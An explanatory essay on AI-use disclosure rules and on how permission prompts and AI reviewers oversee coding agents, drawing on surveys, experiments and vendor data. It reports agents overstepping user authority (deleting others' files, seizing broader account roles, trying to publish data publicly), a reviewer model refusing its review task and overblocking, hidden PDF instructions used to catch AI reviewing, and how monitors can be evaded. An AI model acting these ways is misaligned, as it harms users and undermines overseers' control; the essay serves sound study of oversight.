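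A penalty for disclosure is especially harmful to a rule that depends on honesty. If two authors use AI in the same way and readers trust one less because she declares it, she is worse off than the author who broke the rule. The experiments don't show how much of the nondisclosure in journals or courts comes from fear of losing trust, since people who don't know about a rule wouldn't disclose either.

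The Federal Court tried to remove the penalty for disclosure by promising that judges wouldn't hold a declaration against anyone, but it can't promise the same for opponents or clients. It requires declarations so that the other side can check the document more carefully. A lawyer who declares her AI use therefore gets extra scrutiny even if she has verified every citation, while a careless lawyer avoids it by saying nothing.

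### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

Before testing compliance, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) surveyed past reviewers in November 2025 about which rule they would accept (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). In the second survey, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban on AI in reviewing, and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive policy. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that reviewers disagree about which kinds of AI help are acceptable.

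ICML therefore adopted two policies for 2026. Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, though ICML made an exception for "inadvertent use" in tools such as web search and grammar checkers. Policy B let reviewers use AI to understand a paper, find related work and polish their reviews, but not to summarise the paper, assess its strengths and weaknesses or write the review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

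To catch violations, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper that AI models could read but people couldn't see. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, which the organisers had drawn at random for that paper from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who wrote the review without AI would almost never use both phrases by chance. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

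*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method identified 795 reviews by 506 people under Policy A. A person checked every flagged review. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one.

ICML removed the 795 reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and deleted all their work. It gave the heaviest penalty to reviewers whom authors had nominated in return for having their paper considered. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of these nominated reviewers had broken the rule. The rejections also affected co-authors who had followed the rules.

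The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the rate among reviewers who had agreed to the ban was higher. If half of all reviews had been under Policy A, for example, it would have been about 2%. The true rate was probably higher still, because the hidden instructions were publicly known for almost the whole review period and the method mostly catches people who upload the PDF and copy the answer. Someone who typed in her own questions or rewrote the AI's text could easily escape detection.

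These results are hard to explain by confusion alone. The reviewers had agreed to a simple ban, and a grammar checker wouldn't normally produce two random phrases hidden in someone else's PDF. A few may have forgotten which policy applied to them, and those who had accepted either policy may have felt less committed to the ban. Agarwal and colleagues don't judge the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews.

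The method worked because enforcing Policy A required knowing only whether a reviewer had used a language model. It would work much less well for Policy B, which lets reviewers upload the paper. A hidden phrase could then appear because AI wrote the review, which is forbidden, or because AI polished the review in the same conversation in which the reviewer had asked about the paper. The organisers recognised part of this problem when they designed the policies. They knew that allowing polishing meant giving up some detection tools, but they allowed it anyway, partly because about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use AI for polishing and about 40% said a ban on writing help would hamper them.

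ICML had little choice if it wanted willing reviewers, but it could check the ban better than the finer distinction. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, requires authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. Its organisers said they would reject papers submitted to the 2026 conference that had extensive undisclosed use, though they still have to decide what counts as extensive.

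### Records instead of declarations

Authors could disclose their AI use from a record made during the work instead of from memory. Many word processors can keep a *version history*, a series of dated copies of a document, and chatbots can keep a log of requests and answers. Some law firms have started tracking their use of AI in research and drafting, according to the CBA minutes.

Suppose a lawyer's version history shows no paragraph 20 at 2:02 and a finished paragraph of 150 words at 2:03. She must have pasted it in, but it could have come from a chatbot, an old brief or a colleague's email. A chatbot log could show which. If AI had revised a paragraph she wrote herself, comparing the two versions would show whether the meaning had changed. A declaration that AI had helped with paragraph 20 would not show where the text came from or whether its meaning had changed.

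Records are easier to check than declarations, but they aren't proof. Someone who wants to hide AI use can retype the text slowly or use a chatbot on another device. An honest author may have used several programs that keep separate logs or none, and suggestions that appear as she types may leave no record. Even with a complete log, people could disagree about whether a rephrased sentence was editing or drafting, but they would be working from the same facts.

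Loss of privacy is a serious drawback of disclosing chatbot logs in court. A lawyer's log may contain her client's secrets and the arguments she decided not to use, which the other side normally has no right to see. A researcher's log may reveal unpublished ideas or patients' details. People writing in a second language would often have longer logs to explain than native speakers, and people without lawyers might not know how to save a log.

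Reading the records would also take about 7,000 hours a year if a clerk spent 15 minutes on the history of each of the Federal Court's 28,000 filings. That is nearly four years of full-time work for one person. The court expected 32,000 immigration files in 2025, compared with about 6,000 a year before the pandemic, and had no additional judges to handle them.

A more practical rule would have authors and lawyers keep records privately and produce the relevant part when someone raises a specific doubt. In *Hussein*, a duty to produce the research history might have revealed the source of the invented cases after the first direction rather than the fourth. Judges could inspect confidential material themselves before deciding what the other side should see. The same rule would suit a journal editor who doubts a particular paragraph, as long as the author knows before starting work that she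 needs to keep the file.

How much detail a disclosure needs depends on what the AI did. He and Bu used AI to sort journals' policies, and they named the models and published the instructions they gave them so that other researchers can examine that step. They also disclosed "partial language polishing" by three AI tools, but didn't identify the polished sentences. That seems proportionate, since readers need to know how the policies were classified much more than they need to see every earlier version of a sentence.

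For checking a legal citation, a link to the source can be more useful than a record of how the text was written. According to Mach, the Quebec Court of Appeal encourages lawyers to link the cases and laws they cite to credible sources, so readers can open each one. A record of the writing is more valuable when readers have no such source to consult, as when AI has rephrased a witness's account.

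## What trials and usage logs show about permission prompts for AI agents

Agent software can pause until it gets an answer to a request for permission, and it can log both the request and the answer. Most journals and courts lack this kind of record. These logs, along with several experiments from 2026, help show whether people who have to approve an AI's actions actually examine them.

### What each permission mode allows

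A *permission tier* is a setting that fixes which tool calls an agent may make without asking a person. Claude Code has six, which Anthropic calls permission modes:

- **Manual:** the agent can read the project's files and run commands that only look things up. It asks before most other actions.
- **Accept edits:** it can also change, copy, move and delete files in the project folder.
- **Plan:** it investigates and writes a proposal, but normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan.
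- **Auto:** a second AI model reviews most of the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval.
- **Don't ask:** the program refuses anything that would need approval, which suits jobs that run unattended.
- **Bypass permissions:** nearly everything runs without a check. Anthropic recommends this mode only on isolated systems.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, combines two settings. A *sandbox* uses the computer's operating system to limit what the agent's commands can reach, and an approval policy determines when the agent must ask to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual preset lets Codex read and edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. In May 2026, these requests went to the user by default, though users could send them to a reviewing agent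 instead.

The two designs lead to different permission prompts when the programmer at the online shop asks an agent to fix her sales-tax bug, test the fix and upload it to her team's code repository.

| Step | Claude Code, Manual | Claude Code, accept edits | Claude Code, auto | Codex, usual preset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout code | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Change it | Asks | Runs | Runs | Runs |
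| Run the tests | Asks | Asks | Second model reviews | Runs in the sandbox |
| Upload the fix | Asks | Asks | Second model reviews | Asks |

In manual mode, the user has to approve the tests because running them requires a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. Codex can run them without approval because the sandbox limits what they could damage.

Users can adjust the modes with their own rules. If the programmer writes an allow rule for "npm test", the command that runs her tests, Claude Code stops prompting her before running it. An ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode.

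These permission settings are clearer than most disclosure rules. The program sorts each tool call, so two users with the same settings get the same prompts, and nobody has to declare anything. Their weakness is that the type of tool call is often a poor guide to the risk.

### When one command can be routine or a leak

Programmers call uploading code to a shared repository a *push*. The agent does its job if it pushes the shop's code to the team's private repository, but it may publish the shop's passwords if it pushes the same code to a public one. The command can be identical in both cases because the project's settings specify the destination, so a rule that allows or forbids pushes applies equally to both. Auto mode therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

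OpenAI also sorts its own staff's network requests by destination. The policy in its *Running Codex safely* allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

Permission to run Python is even broader than permission to push, because a Python program can delete files, send email or upload a database. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those two percentages are of all users or only of those with a rule. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff also allowed every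 command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

People who answer each prompt individually have a related problem, because the prompt shows the command but not its effects. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper collected 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weak user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had turned prompts off, and in 31, prompts gave the user too little information. The reports were voluntary, so they can't show how often prompts fail.

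Sorting by tool also leaves gaps when an agent can get the same result with a different tool. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague tasks in auto mode. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files in the project folder, which the second model never reviews. When the usual command for a clean-up task wasn't available, the agent often edited the file that recorded the system's state, although the designers had assumed that dangerous actions would go through shell commands.

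Some restrictions can't be written as permission rules. Developers often put security instructions in a project file that the AI reads, such as "never commit secrets", which means never saving passwords into the shared code. A permission rule can match a command or a file's location, but it can't check the file's contents. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) reports that Claude Code's built-in controls could cover 16.6% of these security instructions. That figure came from an automated count, and a comparison with human labels indicated that it was too high.

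### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

Anthropic's comparison with plans is more suggestive. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan is written in ordinary language and describes the whole job, which makes it easier to judge than a line of code. But rejecting a plan often means asking for a revision. The button is labelled "No, keep planning", and a user may press it because the plan is too complicated rather than unsafe.

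Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

Most independent evidence on how people treat permission prompts is self-reported. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was only slightly lower, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Access to the internet or connected tools was the type most commonly approved this way, at 36%, compared with 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

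Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also face more prompts. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the remaining prompts, which is worrying for any rule that relies on approval as the safeguard for highly autonomous agents.

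People described their own habits in this survey, and Wu and colleagues didn't recruit a representative sample. They kept only 203 of 583 responses after discarding suspicious ones. The survey is better evidence that reviewing code and approving actions are separate habits than of the exact percentages.

People who do consider a request seem to use better criteria than its type. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. "Don't ask again" turns an approval into a rule, but Salerno and colleagues warn software companies not to treat even repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who has clicked "yes" 30 times may just be tired.

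### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous requests by planting one in each session of a study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were in a coding study, but not which part of their behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

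The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed. Both allowed 110.

Testers also blocked only about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, down from about 17% early in a session, whereas auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, and it fits older research on security warnings. But people who approve quickly may also get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to plant the dangerous command, and if it didn't, part of the decline could come from quick approvers making up more of the testers late in sessions.

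Anthropic had a strong interest in the result because it was testing its own product while making it the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they lost nothing by approving the deletion of a stranger's practice files. The programmer at the online shop would lose her customers' orders, and she would know which database is the live one. Both differences probably made the testers less careful than real users, though getting from 14% to 89% would take much more care.

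The choice of commands may also have favoured the software, because a classifier should recognise clearly dangerous commands, while an owner's knowledge matters most for commands that look ordinary. A catch rate also does not show how many harmless commands the software would have blocked. Anthropic measured that separately on 10,000 real actions by its employees and found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4%.

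An independent experiment found people more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked roughly 60% of the unwanted actions and the automated reviewer about 54%, a small difference for a study of this size.

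The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Yan's participants judged practice examples first, then answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved an unwanted action. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among possibly dozens of safe ones, as a real programmer would. People seem able to judge requests when problems are common and the session is short, but those conditions are rare in programming.

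Yan's third group did worst, although its rules covered consequences rather than tools. Each participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. Choosing "ask" was understandable, because three of the four categories included both actions the task required and actions nobody had requested. For example, one rule about deletion can't tell an agent to delete spam but keep family photos.

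### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a company's live database. The model found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm from actions the user hadn't explicitly requested.

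This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the testers' study, but the sessions weren't a random sample. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions was flagged in each mode. If its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 5% of auto sessions, for example, 10,000 manual sessions would contain about six with serious harm and 10,000 auto sessions would contain 12, which would reverse the published ranking.

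Users may also choose manual approval for dangerous work. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. If many others do the same, serious accidents would be more common in manual sessions simply because more of those sessions involve systems where a serious accident can happen. The figures give no sign that auto mode causes more severe harm in flagged sessions, but they can't show that it prevents harm.

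### Judging the action instead of the tool

Auto mode sorts most tool calls by their likely effects. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, but ignores allow rules as broad as the one for Python. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the *classifier*.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. It then re-examines only the flagged actions, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests on its employees' work, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

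Most of the classifier's criteria fall under three questions, including whether anyone can undo the action and where the action sends data. The classifier normally blocks an agent from permanently destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it delete jobs it created itself. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which the classifier blocked.

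Last, the classifier checks whether the action fits the request. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full control of the account, and the classifier blocked it. Permission to "force-push", which overwrites the shared history of the code, lifts the block only if the user names the branch, meaning the particular version of the code.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

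Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. A separate agent rates how risky each action is and how clearly the user authorised it. It refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user authorised them clearly enough. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, so three actions reached a person instead of 720.

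These reviewers quickly became standard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began as an optional preview on one of the company's business plans. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on three plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions at organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

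The case for the change is partly safety and partly convenience. If people approve 86% of dangerous commands, replacing them with a check that misses 11% is a large improvement, even allowing for the artificial setting. A workable automatic check may also keep users out of bypass mode, where nothing is checked. Outside firms tested auto mode against simulated attacks, and one found that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the mode. As for convenience, Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

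### What the classifiers miss

Anthropic's least favourable result, from its earlier post, is that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated one user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

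The independent results look far worse. In Ji and colleagues' tests, 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority went ahead. The classifier missed 70% even of those it reviewed. But the tasks were deliberately vague, so the results aren't an estimate for everyday work.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same 128 tasks to find out why. It tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba. In one task, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files in a certain range. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

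In the first run, the three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of such actions. But for 132 of the 143, the restriction wasn't in the request or in anything the agent had read, so a reviewer could only have guessed it. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could change, such as only a named person's files in a named project. They had the reviewers judge the same actions again, with and without the sentence.

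| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Adding one sentence that stated the task's limits led the reviewer to allow fewer unauthorised actions and also block less legitimate work, so it had not simply become stricter. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 attempts. This is strong evidence that stating the limits of a task matters more than classifying its steps as deletions, edits or uploads. But the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would leave things out, and Yan's participants were reluctant to settle permissions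 in advance at all.

Some errors remained even with clear limits. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and the Claude Code and Qwen Code reviewers don't read the earlier output that shows whose job it is. Anthropic withholds that output because it could contain text designed to mislead the reviewer, but this also makes honest mistakes harder to catch. In a separate test with the limits stated, reviewers missed 60% of job cancellations without the output and 4% with it.

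Codex had a different problem. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. For nearly all of these, it wrote that the effects were small or reversible. Judging an action by its consequences is better than judging it by the tool used, but it can still allow minor harms that nobody agreed to. A colleague whose files disappear, for example, might not care that the loss was small.

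### An AI that checks an AI

In both products, the reviewer and the agent usually come from the same company, so they could share a misunderstanding, and the reviewer would then approve the agent's mistake. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate reviewer has a narrower job than the agent, which is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle.

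Using a different or stronger model doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions from the vague tasks, and the models missed between 29% and 87% of the unauthorised ones. When Claude Code used Claude Opus 5.5 for its reviews, the model refused to complete the second stage every time. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer, so misses fell from ten in 24 to one, but wrongful blocks in another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

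OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't apply. Claude Code has partly the same weakness, because it doesn't review edits to project files. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can inspect them afterwards, but this protects only programmers who actually inspect them.

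### Whether people still pay attention

Users were already letting Claude Code run without manual approval before auto mode existed. Anthropic's report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), analysed sessions from when manual approval was still the default. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users let Claude run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Anthropic noted that part of this increase may reflect users changing the default settings to give Claude more independence as they became familiar with its abilities. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

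Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9%, up from 5%. This suggests that they had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. Inside Anthropic, however, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, as Claude became more successful at the hardest tasks. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) also reports that, among agents more widely, people supervised 73% of actions in some way and 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Anthropic couldn't separate real work from safety exercises in those data, so the 0.8% figure may not reflect everyday risk.

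In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers interrupted the agent mostly because it had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a bad approach (54%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. A rule-maker who used interruptions as evidence of safety oversight would mostly be counting disagreements about how to write the software.

Auto mode may also remove useful clarifying questions, because it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask what the user wants. Of the surveyed developers, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that these developers are right, because vague limits caused most of the reviewers' mistakes. Asking once at the start whether the agent may delete only the user's own files or the whole team's could prevent more harm than 50 prompts about individual deletions.

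Some engineers already save their attention for the decisions that matter most to them. One at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his own code but checks each comment before it goes to a colleague. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

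Asking less often probably isn't enough to make that review effective, since Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompt also has to include information a person can judge. Wu and colleagues report that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems. A prompt that listed the files a command would delete, and who owned them, would let the programmer make a similar comparison before she clicked "yes".
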